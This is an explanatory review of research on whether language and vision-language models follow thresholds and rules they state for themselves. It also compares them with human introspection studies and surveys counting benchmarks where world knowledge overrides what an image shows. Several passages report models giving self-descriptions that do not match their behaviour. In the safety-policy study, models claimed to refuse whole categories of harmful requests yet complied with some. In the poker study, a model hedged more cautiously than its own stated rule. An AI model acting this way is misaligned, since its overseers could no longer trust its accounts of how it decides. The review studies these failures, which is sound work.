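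The evidence that colour priors cause the extra errors on objects in their usual colour is therefore fairly good, though the lines may account for part of the gap between objects and shapes. The errors on shapes are also large. GPT-5-mini's error on shapes is about half its error on objects in their usual colour, and for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B the proportion is 70% or more. Nemitz and colleagues reasonably write that priors have no effect for shapes, but the models still break their rules there, so something other than a colour prior must be the cause.

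The counterfactual condition is harder to interpret. Expecting strawberries to be red gives a model no obvious reason to call a mostly white strawberry blue. Yet every model had a higher error on counterfactual objects than on shapes, from less than half a point higher for GPT-5 to nearly 8 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Nemitz and colleagues suggest that recognising the object activates its usual colour, which competes with the image and the stated rule. This could explain why answers become less orderly, but not why they favour blue over white. Perhaps a model that recognises a strawberry treats its white parts as not yet coloured in.

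### Does the experiment refute the difficulty account?

Nemitz and colleagues argue that difficulty can't explain why models break their stated rules, because models find it trivial to recognise a colour and because the question of whether a half-red apple is red has no correct answer for them to miss. The position of the errors supports this argument. If models were bad at judging areas, they should make mistakes on both sides of their threshold, mostly close to it. Instead, faithfulness was lowest between 20 and 50% coverage, below the thresholds the models had stated. If a model with a threshold of 50% says "red" at 10%, the error is too large to be a slight misjudgement of area.

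Nemitz and colleagues tested perception directly by asking each model what percentage of the object's pixels had the colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini stayed close to the true figures, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate, so some of their rule violations may come from misjudging the area. Claude Opus 4.6 also follows its rules fairly well, and its error on objects in their usual colour is only 2.2 points higher than on shapes. GPT-5-mini is therefore the main evidence that a model can estimate the coloured area accurately and still break its rule because of what the object is.

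Even an accurate estimate of coverage in a separate test doesn't show that the model had the same figure when it named the colour. It may estimate coverage well when that is its only task, but badly or not at all when asked for a colour. In the apple example, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates for the same drawing ranged from 10–15% to 30–40%, depending on the order of the questions.

Two other results are what we would expect if models break their stated rules because the task is hard. Weaker models, for which the same task is presumably harder, were generally less faithful, although GPT-5-mini had a lower error than GPT-5 on shapes. Violations were also concentrated at intermediate coverage, where it is harder to tell which side of the threshold an image falls on. Priors may explain this concentration equally well, since they should have the most influence when the visual evidence is unclear.

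The colour experiment is good evidence against the claim that reasoning becomes unfaithful only when tasks get hard. But it is consistent with Jia and Mu's results, which suggest that a written rule would have little influence on an easy judgement, and it may be an example of what they found.

### Is applying a number the hard part?

Besides recognising red, which may be trivial, the task requires a model to compare an amount with a threshold and act on the result. Two experiments with text-only tasks suggest that models often fail to do this even when they have both numbers.

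Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a factual question, the model's own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and a rule to abstain if that probability was below a given threshold. With a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 1 means that decisions switch exactly as the rule requires and 0 means that the threshold has no effect.

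The models did better when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.182, and the versions of one model, Tulu 3, went from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. So some of these models can apply a threshold to a bare number but mostly fail to when the prompt includes a real question. This resembles the difference between shapes and objects, though no colour prior is involved. The comparison is limited because the version without a question used only one prompt for each combination of numbers. Tulu 3's decisions also depended partly on its own assessment of whether the answer was correct, so it may have discounted the stated probability.

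Larger models may do this better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with the question present. But when Moon had it answer or abstain on real questions without giving it the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 points. Only Qwen3.5-9B, among the models in the colour study, is known to be near this size, so Moon's results are weak evidence about the commercial models.

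*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also in the colour study, on poker. Before each move, the model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need to break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. Its rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the break-even chance by more than 5 percentage points, but it decided only to call, explaining that the hand was of "marginal strength".

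Such misapplications made up 33.4% of the errors that Wang could classify. In 99.5% of the misapplications, the model chose a more cautious move than its rule required. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so Wang concludes that the cause is partly a habit of hedging. When the prompt told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

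The violations in the colour study are also one-sided, so it is unlikely that Claude Haiku 4.5 breaks its rule there simply because it can't compare numbers. The model seems to often give a default answer instead of following the rule, whether that default is caution in poker or an early "red" for an apple. Nemitz and colleagues don't report testing Wang's instruction to apply the threshold mechanically, but it would be easy to try on the colour task. If it removed most violations, the remaining ones would be a better measure of what the model can't do.

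Wang also found that measurement errors can make a model look inconsistent. When software inferred Claude Haiku 4.5's poker decision from its free-text reasoning, 26.4% of moves seemed to contradict it. When the model wrote the decision on a labelled line, only 0.7% did. Most of the apparent inconsistency had come from the software picking up moves that the model had only considered. A reply about an apple can likewise contain several percentages, some for coverage and one for the threshold. If a program mistook a coverage estimate for the threshold, the threshold would seem to change with the image. The rule prompt quoted in the colour study doesn't specify a fixed format for the threshold, though the separate question about coverage does specify one for its answer.

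### Is a pixel count what the question asks for?

In ordinary speech, people call a car red even when its windows and tyres take up more of the picture than its paint, so an object's colour needn't be the colour of most of its pixels. White areas in a line drawing of an apple can mean either that the apple is white or that nobody has coloured those areas yet. In the second case, "red" is a sensible answer for an apple with a few red patches, because red is the only colour anyone has used on it.

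This reading does not fully excuse the models. People who saw the same question mostly answered "white" at 10% coverage, although they chose from buttons, one of which was labelled "white". The models also treated shapes differently from objects, and it isn't clear why the white part of a pentagon should count as white when the white part of an apple does not. GPT-5-mini also set the 50% threshold itself, and it should not have written a rule based on pixel counts if it does not use them to decide the colour of an apple.

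The objection does affect the diagnosis, however. Nemitz and colleagues write that world knowledge "systematically overrides introspective rules", which assumes that the rule was already in force. The model may instead have answered the colour question as it always would, and produced a percentage only because it was prompted for a rule. Its self-description would then be wrong, but the rule and the prior would not have conflicted. Both accounts predict colour answers below the stated threshold. Asking the model whether the apple is red *by the rule just stated* could separate them. If it then answered correctly, it could follow its rule but hadn't interpreted the ordinary question as a request to do so.

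### Stated rules in text-only models

Models also break their own rules when there is no image. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four language models to state their safety policies for 45 categories of harmful request, including whether they always refuse or make exceptions. Mittal then sent them test requests in new conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched the policies they had stated.

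| Model | Agreement with its own policy | Categories with no testable policy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 0% |

Most violations came from models that claimed to refuse every request in a category and then complied with some. Many of the requests were reworded versions of harmful prompts, and models refused these much less often than the originals, so some violations may come from failing to recognise a harmful request. The most consistent model, o4-mini, was the only one of the four built for extended reasoning. It failed to state a clear policy for 13 of the 45 categories, which Mittal left out of its score.

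In other settings, the gap between what models say they will do and what they do is small. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that three text models expressed a strong commitment to their instructions in every run and broke them under pressure in only 2.9 to 6.2% of runs. But because the models always promised to comply, their promises could not be used to predict which runs would break the instructions.

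These studies make it less likely that colour priors are the main reason models break their stated rules in general. But they measure something different from the colour study. The models in Mittal's study stated their policies in one conversation and acted in another, so they had no access to what they had written. In three of the four versions of the colour test, the model either had its rule in its context or wrote it in the same reply as its answer.

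Nobody seems to have published a reply to the colour study or repeated it on newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Nemitz and colleagues have released the images and code, so the study would be fairly easy to replicate. Newer models might score well, since Claude Opus 4.6 already had an error below 9% in every condition.

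## How people did on the same test

Nemitz and colleagues also gave their colour test to people, to find out whether only models break their stated rules. People also missed their stated thresholds by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that people follow their rules but misjudge how much colour a drawing has, though the trial did not measure that misjudgement.

### The trial

Nemitz and colleagues recruited 183 people in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They excluded eight who more than twice chose a colour that wasn't in the picture, and two who failed an attention check, which left 173.

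Each participant saw 90 drawings: 39 of objects in their usual colour, 12 of objects in a counterfactual colour, and 39 of shapes. Participants answered the same question as the models by pressing one of three buttons, labelled with white, the colour used for that drawing, and a colour that did not appear. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The survey took 13.6 minutes on average, or about nine seconds per drawing.

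Participants stated a threshold only once, using a slider from 0 to 100 to choose what percentage of an object's pixels should be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. One group did this before seeing any drawings and the other after seeing them all.

The models had to come up with a rule themselves, while people only had to supply a number. But the models stated a rule for every image, usually just before naming the colour, while people in the first group had to remember theirs through 90 drawings.

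### What people said and did

| Threshold question | Mean stated threshold | Empirical threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60.05% | 33% | 27 points |
| After the drawings | 51.84% | 26% | 26 points |

Both groups called objects coloured at roughly half the coverage they had stated as their threshold. Their faithfulness to the stated thresholds fell to about 30% when half of a drawing was coloured, while their faithfulness to the empirical thresholds stayed above 80%. Participants were least confident and least faithful between 20 and 55% coverage.

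The type of drawing made no noticeable difference to people's colour answers, confidence or faithfulness. At 20% coverage, for example, people answered "white" about 70% of the time whether the object had its usual colour or a counterfactual one.

### The case for a difference in kind

Nemitz and colleagues argue that people try to follow their rules but overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. If a drawing with 33% coverage looks 60% covered, someone with a 60% threshold will call it red and believe they are following their rule. GPT-5-mini can estimate coverage accurately but still breaks its rule.

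People who set a threshold first stated a higher one than the other group, and their answers switched at higher coverage. Between 5 and 50% coverage, they chose the colour significantly less often. Nemitz and colleagues infer from these differences that stating a rule influenced the answers that followed.

That inference is plausible, but the question may simply have made people think about percentages of pixels and become more cautious about calling an object red, even if they never compared a drawing with their number. The second group had no stated threshold to follow while it answered, yet its gap was about as large. Overestimation could still explain this, since people might follow an unspoken threshold but overstate it when asked for a percentage.

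### Were people more faithful than the models?

People don't look especially faithful by the standard used for the models. Their low point of about 30% is below GPT-5-mini's 40%, and only Qwen3.5-9B did clearly worse, at about 20%.

A rough calculation suggests that people's average error rate was unremarkable too. Someone who states a threshold of 60% but switches at 33% breaks the rule at 40, 50 and 55% coverage, three of the 13 levels, or 23%. Someone who states 52% but switches at 26% also breaks it at three levels. GPT-5-mini's average error rate was only slightly above 23% for objects in their usual colour, and about half that for shapes. Participants' thresholds varied widely, so their true rate may be quite different from 23%, but these averages give no reason to think that people broke their rules much less often than the models did.

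The figure of over 80% comes from a more lenient test, which compares people's answers with an empirical threshold derived from those same answers. The answers will mostly match that threshold as long as people switch from "white" to "red" at a fairly steady level of coverage. A model that said "red" for every apple with at least 10% coverage, and "white" below that, would score 100% on this test even if it had stated a threshold of 50%. The human result therefore shows that people answered consistently, but not that they followed the rule they had stated.

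### Can overestimation explain the gap?

According to Nemitz and colleagues, *Human factors in color-based image retrieval* (Chan and Wang, 2004) found that people overestimate coverage by 10–20% even in simple displays. That is too little to make a drawing with 33% coverage look 60% covered. The drawing would look 43–53% covered if the 10–20% means percentage points, or 36–40% covered if it means a share of the true figure. People may overestimate more when the colour is scattered in patches over a line drawing, but the trial did not test this.

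The other study they cite, *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), doesn't help much. It examined whether people overestimate how much the items in a set vary in colour or size, which is different from judging how much of a surface has a given colour.

Nemitz and colleagues asked the models, but not the human participants, to estimate coverage. If overestimating coverage excuses people's violations, it should also excuse some violations by the models that overestimated it, which include GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. In that case, the contrast between human and model errors depends mostly on GPT-5-mini.

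People who saw the same set of drawings showed almost no agreement about the threshold, which Nemitz and colleagues reasonably expected, since the threshold is a personal judgement. But with so much variation, a two-to-one ratio between the averages does not show that anyone followed their own rule. The ratio would be the same if one person stated 90%, another stated 30%, and both switched at 30%.

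### What survives the objections

These objections don't affect the finding that people showed no prior effect, because it doesn't depend on their stated thresholds. At the same coverage, people gave much the same answers for red apples, blue strawberries and yellow pentagons, while the models did not. When the drawing was plain black and white (0% coverage), people never chose the object's usual colour, although they had a button for it, whereas most of the models sometimes named a colour.

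The buttons may have helped people by reminding them that "white" was an acceptable answer. The models had to come up with that answer without a list of options. Giving the models the same three options would show how much the list helps.

Nemitz and colleagues also checked whether the models were less faithful on objects because the object drawings had denser lines. They multiplied each drawing's coverage by the share of its pixels that were not white before colouring, then compared objects and shapes for which this product was similar. In this comparison, the models were 5 to 32 percentage points less faithful on objects in their usual colour than on shapes. For people, the difference was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

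However, this check compares objects with shapes that have much more colour. For example, an object with 34% non-white pixels and 20% coverage gets the same result as a shape with 14% non-white pixels and about 49% coverage. This difference in coverage could itself create or hide a gap in faithfulness. Comparing people's answers at equal coverage is simpler and gives better evidence that the type of object doesn't affect their answers.

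### Do people know how they decide?

Psychologists have long doubted people's accounts of their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain a choice using a theory about what would plausibly cause it, and the explanation is accurate when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible.

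In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone said it had not affected their choice.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of categories such as detergents. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" instead.

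Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most found the hardest solution, swinging one cord like a pendulum, only after Maier had casually set a cord in motion. Fewer than a third reported using this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen another hint, which Maier had shown to be useless, and all of them credited that one instead.

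These findings suggest another explanation for the human results in the colour study. People may state a threshold, such as "about half", because it sounds reasonable, and then judge each drawing by its general look. The mean of 52% among those who answered last fits this explanation, though it fits others too. If the explanation is right, people stated a rule they never used, and the models may have done the same. The human and model errors would then be similar in kind, even though only the models' errors depend on the type of object.

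### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people's explanations to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Even so, their studies can't show how often people's explanations are wrong in everyday life.

Other psychologists, including Ericsson and Simon, defended verbal reports. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Ericsson and Simon's dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of a polarised debate about introspection. Ericsson and Simon trust what people say while working on a problem more than the explanations they give afterwards. By that standard, one number stated before or after 90 drawings is a weak test of what people know about their decisions, and asking them to think aloud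 as they answered would be a better one.

The older studies are also limited because they mostly reveal errors in groups. The stocking experiment shows that position influenced many choices, but not which ones, so nobody can say that a particular shopper's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could show when an individual gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

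### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person judged 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and at most 26% including those they reported later. How similar the two faces were made no difference. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews confirmed that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

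People gave reasons for the swapped faces that were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. They must have made up some of these reasons to fit the swapped face, because they cited a feature that the face they chose did not have. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, even though the person had missed the swap. For example, someone said that a woman was smiling when the face now in front of them was solemn.

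This makes it harder to argue that unfaithful explanations set models apart from people. But the participants had not stated a rule before choosing, so the experiment can't show whether people follow a rule they have just stated.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it is among the most cited in research on consciousness but no experimental programme had continued its work. Choice blindness has since provided one way to do so. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) uses choice blindness to study when people's introspection fails without their noticing.

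### How to settle the comparison

The most useful addition would be to ask people to estimate how much of each drawing is coloured. Researchers could ask this after the colour questions, so that the estimates didn't influence those answers. If overestimation explains the whole gap, people who stated 60% and switched at 33% should estimate a drawing with 33% coverage at about 60%. If they estimated it at 45%, overestimation would account for 12 of the 27 points and something else would explain the other 15. Researchers could then score both people and models by their own estimates of coverage instead of the true figures.

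Nemitz and colleagues could also use the answers they already have to test whether people follow personal rules. If they do, those who state higher thresholds should also switch at higher coverage. Overestimation would lower the switching points but should leave most of that relationship intact. If a participant's stated threshold predicted that person's answers no better than another participant's did, it would be hard to argue that people were following their own rules.

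A new trial could also assign the rules, telling some people to call an object red once red covers 30% of it and others once it covers 70%. If both groups started calling objects red at about the same coverage, overestimation could not be the explanation, because people who followed their assigned rules would switch at different points even if they misjudged the area.

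## How world knowledge overrides the image

The colour study can show that a prior shifts a model's answers, but not that it makes them wrong, because a half-red apple has no correct colour. Counting questions do have correct answers. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and a model answers "four", it has probably relied on what it learned about dogs. It may be able to count the legs but fail to do so because it recalls the usual number first, or it may be unable to count them and fall back on the usual number.

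Tests of this kind go back at least to HallusionBench, a 2024 benchmark that pairs 181 hand-altered images with mostly yes-or-no questions. Later researchers changed the questions, because a question that names the object or contains a false claim could mislead a model by itself.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models, all from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. This study is separate from the one on recognition and knowledge by Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues.

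For the animal pictures, o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept the 91 animals whose extra leg was clear: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Image generators also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and placed the altered logos on realistic cars and shoes.

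The researchers made the other pictures with code. They added or removed one star or stripe on a flag, removed or replaced one piece on a chessboard, and added or removed one row or column on boards for games such as Go and sudoku. They also altered optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and drew grids of dots or tally marks in which a single cell broke the pattern. The benchmark has 1,392 images, counting each picture in three sizes.

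On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified the subject and gave the right answer every time. Their average results on the benchmark were very different:

| Subject | Correct answer | Usual answer, wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
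| **Average** | **17%** | **76%** |

The 17% average overstates how well the models did, because the illusion questions have only two possible answers and half of the illusions are unaltered. The models got 24% right on the altered illusions and averaged 11% on the other six subjects.

Models also seem to fill in details to match the rest of the picture, so not all of these errors come from world knowledge. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so no model could have memorised them, yet 56% of the wrong answers about the odd cell matched the pattern of its neighbours.

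The models failed even when shown a normal animal next to its altered copy. They detected the difference in the number of legs in only 12% of cases, while guessing would have been right in 50%. People who looked at an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, so the extra legs weren't hard to see.

### Backgrounds, instructions and longer reasoning

To find out what triggers the usual answer, Vo and colleagues removed the background, leaving only the part of the picture the question was about. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%.

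These figures also imply that other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. So of the 41-percentage-point drop in usual answers, roughly half became correct answers and half became different mistakes. The background encourages the usual answer, but models often still miscount without it. Larger images helped little, with accuracy at 15% on the smallest and 18% on the largest.

Instructions improved accuracy only slightly. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised it by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7 points.

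On some of the questions, the accuracy of models that reason before answering rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell. The share of usual answers kept falling, so other wrong answers must have become more common when reasoning was longest. Vo and colleagues call this "overthinking". But the length of reasoning was not fixed, and the models may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them, which would produce the same decline. The pattern also doesn't show whether the models used the image again while reasoning.

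Some models often answered without using the reasoning or tools available to them. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions. When o4-mini had tools to crop and enlarge the image, it used them on only 30% of questions. It got 52% right when it used them, against 25% overall, but it chose which questions to use them on, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

### Newer models and smaller counts

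Some of these tasks are hard even without a prior. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that gives the usual number may be unable to count that many. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using mostly small counts. Its dataset has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. It covers 379 subjects, and the researchers checked every pair by hand.

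The study tested 14 open models and two commercial ones from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. The average score fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones. Humans scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones, but each answer was a majority vote of 25 people, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse.

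Newer models therefore still make these errors. The two benchmarks use different pictures and question formats, so the higher scores here don't measure progress. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. The questions were multiple choice with four options, one of which was the usual count, so random errors would have matched it about a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they gave the usual count about as often as they did with multiple choice.

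The errors also depended on the kind of alteration. The models gave the usual count in 64 to 67% of cases when a part was missing, but in only 22 to 36% when there were extra parts. An extra part adds something to the image that contradicts the prior, whereas a missing part leaves only a gap.

Ambiguous instructions explain at most a small part of the errors. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about the species, and a fifth leg could look like a fault in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

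Two further changes had small effects. Letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised the average for all 16 models by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error. But a model can still recognise an animal from an unblurred leg or feather, so blurring doesn't completely remove the influence of prior knowledge.

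The animal's name seems to matter less than its appearance. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference in CounterCount. Vo and colleagues instead added names to neutral questions, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 points for the two models they tested. Most of that drop came from chess pieces. Accuracy didn't drop for animals, but it was already near zero and could hardly have fallen further.

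Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones, but in CounterCount, larger models did better in every open family except Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues compared only two pairs of older models, so CounterCount is better evidence about current ones.

### Missing skill or dominant prior?

A model can answer correctly about ordinary pictures from memory, so a drop in accuracy on altered ones doesn't show whether it lacks a skill or has the skill but doesn't use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to distinguish these two possibilities by showing models worked examples before the question.

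Each example, called a demonstration, is a picture with a question and the correct answer. Demonstrations go into the prompt and don't change the model's weights. If 16 of them are enough for a model to count a peacock's three legs, it must have been able to count them already, because so few examples are unlikely to teach a new visual skill.

Wang and colleagues used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. Their main set has 650 usual images and 510 counterfactual ones. In each counterfactual image, they changed only the property being tested, for instance by making a stop sign diamond-shaped. They generated both kinds with Gemini so that models couldn't tell them apart by style. Two annotators who didn't know the intended answer had to agree on each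 image.

They also balanced the demonstrations so that, as far as possible, each answer appeared equally often, and usual images appeared as often as counterfactual ones. Otherwise, a model shown mostly three-legged animals could improve by answering "three" without using the image.

They describe what the demonstrations do with a formula:

p(A | I, Q, D) = Σₛ p(A | I, Q, s) × p(s | I, Q, D)

A is an answer, I the image, Q the question, D the demonstrations and s a strategy for answering. The first factor is the chance that a strategy produces the answer, and the second is the weight the model gives to that strategy. The sum runs over all strategies, but the two that matter here are recalling what is usual and using what is visible. On this account, demonstrations move weight from recalling what is usual to using what is visible, without making either strategy better.

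Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model shown a three-legged peacock answers "three" 2% of the time when it relies on recall and 90% of the time when it counts. If the model gives recall a weight of 0.8 and counting 0.2, its chance of answering correctly is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 20%. If demonstrations change the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the chance rises to 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.90, or about 64%.

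The table also includes an ordinary peacock, for which recall is right 98% of the time, and a weaker model that counts correctly only 40% of the time.

| Picture | How often counting is right | Correct without demonstrations | Correct with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three legs | 90% | 20% | 64% |
| Two legs | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| Three legs | 40% | 10% | 29% |
| Two legs | 40% | 86% | 57% |

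The shift helps a lot on the unusual picture and does little harm on the ordinary one if the model counts well. A model that counts badly benefits less and does much worse on ordinary pictures, where it had been getting the right answers from its prior.

### What the demonstrations changed

With 16 demonstrations, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points of accuracy on counterfactual images and 2.9 points on usual ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on usual ones. Five models with roughly 30 billion parameters, from different families or generations, all improved on the two kinds of image combined, by between 9.7 and 30.3 points.

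Wang and colleagues argue that if demonstrations only taught the answer format, accuracy would improve equally on both kinds of image. Accuracy on usual images was already close to the maximum, so it had little room to rise. But a model that gets nearly all the usual images right must already know how to answer, so the format explanation still doesn't hold.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the demonstrations may make the model rely less on its prior without changing how it examines the image. Half of them show unusual animals, which suggests that odd pictures are common in this test. In either case, the model most likely gets the right answer from the picture. Demonstrations with only ordinary animals would help separate the two effects.

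Wang and colleagues also used a technique that gives a model's visual tokens approximate meanings in words, then blocked the tokens that pointed to the usual answer, such as those that meant "peacock". Without any demonstrations, this raised accuracy on leg counting by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 points for Gemma 4 31B, and by smaller or similar amounts on colour and shape. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less on every task. This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors.

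### Where demonstrations fail

The benefit was smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. If the prior were the only obstacle, the number of legs shouldn't matter. Wang and colleagues then removed the prior by using 450 pictures, each showing 8 to 16 simple shapes. Demonstrations didn't reliably help, and they reduced accuracy for some numbers, such as 10 and 15. So models do lack some counting skill, at least for larger counts.

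CounterCount shows a similar pattern. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when there were two parts to count, but only 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline in this way, presumably because the models didn't need to count.

Vo and colleagues had less success with demonstrations. They showed models one normal animal and one with five legs before asking about another altered animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of o4-mini's replies included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly. The results don't conflict with the later study's, because two examples are far fewer than 16 and o4-mini is a different kind of model from those in that study.

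Vo and colleagues then labelled the examples as verified and told the models that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers in which o4-mini gave the usual number fell to 13%, but only 8% of its answers were right. In the other four-fifths or so, it gave a different wrong number, so it seems to lack the skill of counting legs. GPT-4.1 got 61% right, but it might have guessed some of these answers, because about three-quarters of the altered animals had five legs, the same number as in the altered example.

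The test is therefore better at detecting a skill than at ruling one out. If demonstrations correct an error, the model probably had the skill. If they don't, the model may lack the skill, have too strong a prior, or give the demonstrations too little weight.

### Remembered and seen colours

In some tests, models follow the image rather than their world knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors*, the study that compared "this strawberry" with "most strawberries", uses a dataset called Visual CounterFact. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues built it by changing the hue of 575 objects while keeping their texture and shading, and by making 877 pictures that reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects, such as a fly that is bigger than a strawberry.

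They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. Asked for the colour of *this* strawberry, the models were right 82 to 84% of the time on altered pictures, only 0.4 to 4.2 points less than on ordinary ones. Most of their errors were close shades, such as gold for yellow. Asked about *most* strawberries, they did much worse when the picture was altered:

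| Model | "Most" question, ordinary picture | "Most" question, altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 85% | 43% |

Here the image overrode knowledge that the models had, even though the question asked for that knowledge. So priors don't always override images. Colour may differ from counting because a blue strawberry is blue all over, so many visual tokens carry the same evidence, whereas a fifth leg fills a small part of the picture and matters only if the model counts. But priors can also cause errors about colour. In the study by Wang and colleagues, demonstrations raised accuracy on animals in unusual colours by 15 to 19 points for the two largest Qwen3-VL models, so those models had been making avoidable errors.

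*Pixels Versus Priors* uses early decoding to see how the remembered colour competes with the seen one. A model processes its input in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's result into a prediction. In early decoding, researchers apply that conversion to an earlier layer's result to see which word the model would have produced at that point.

When LLaVA-Next was shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour *most* strawberries are, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers, but "blue" often overtook it in the final layers. When the question was about *this* strawberry, the model settled on "blue" by the middle layers and rarely changed. So both colours were available inside the model, and the question influenced which one ended up more probable.

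Steering gives more direct evidence for the same point. The researchers took the difference between the activations for these two questions, averaged it over the altered pictures, and added it at the last position of the prompt. On average, this switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual colour or size to the one shown in the picture.

This is strong evidence that the models could produce either answer, but weaker evidence about why they make mistakes. The direction comes from two different questions, so adding it may make the model behave as if someone had asked the other question, and the model may miscount legs for a different reason.

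### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Researchers can also study this process through attention, by measuring which parts of an image a model draws on as it answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each image that contains the answer.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attended mainly to the text of the question. Later layers gave relatively more attention to the image, though text always received more attention per token. The later layers also focused on small regions of the image, which usually matched the boxes. Other model families behaved similarly. They attended more to the boxed region than to the rest of the image even when their answers were wrong.

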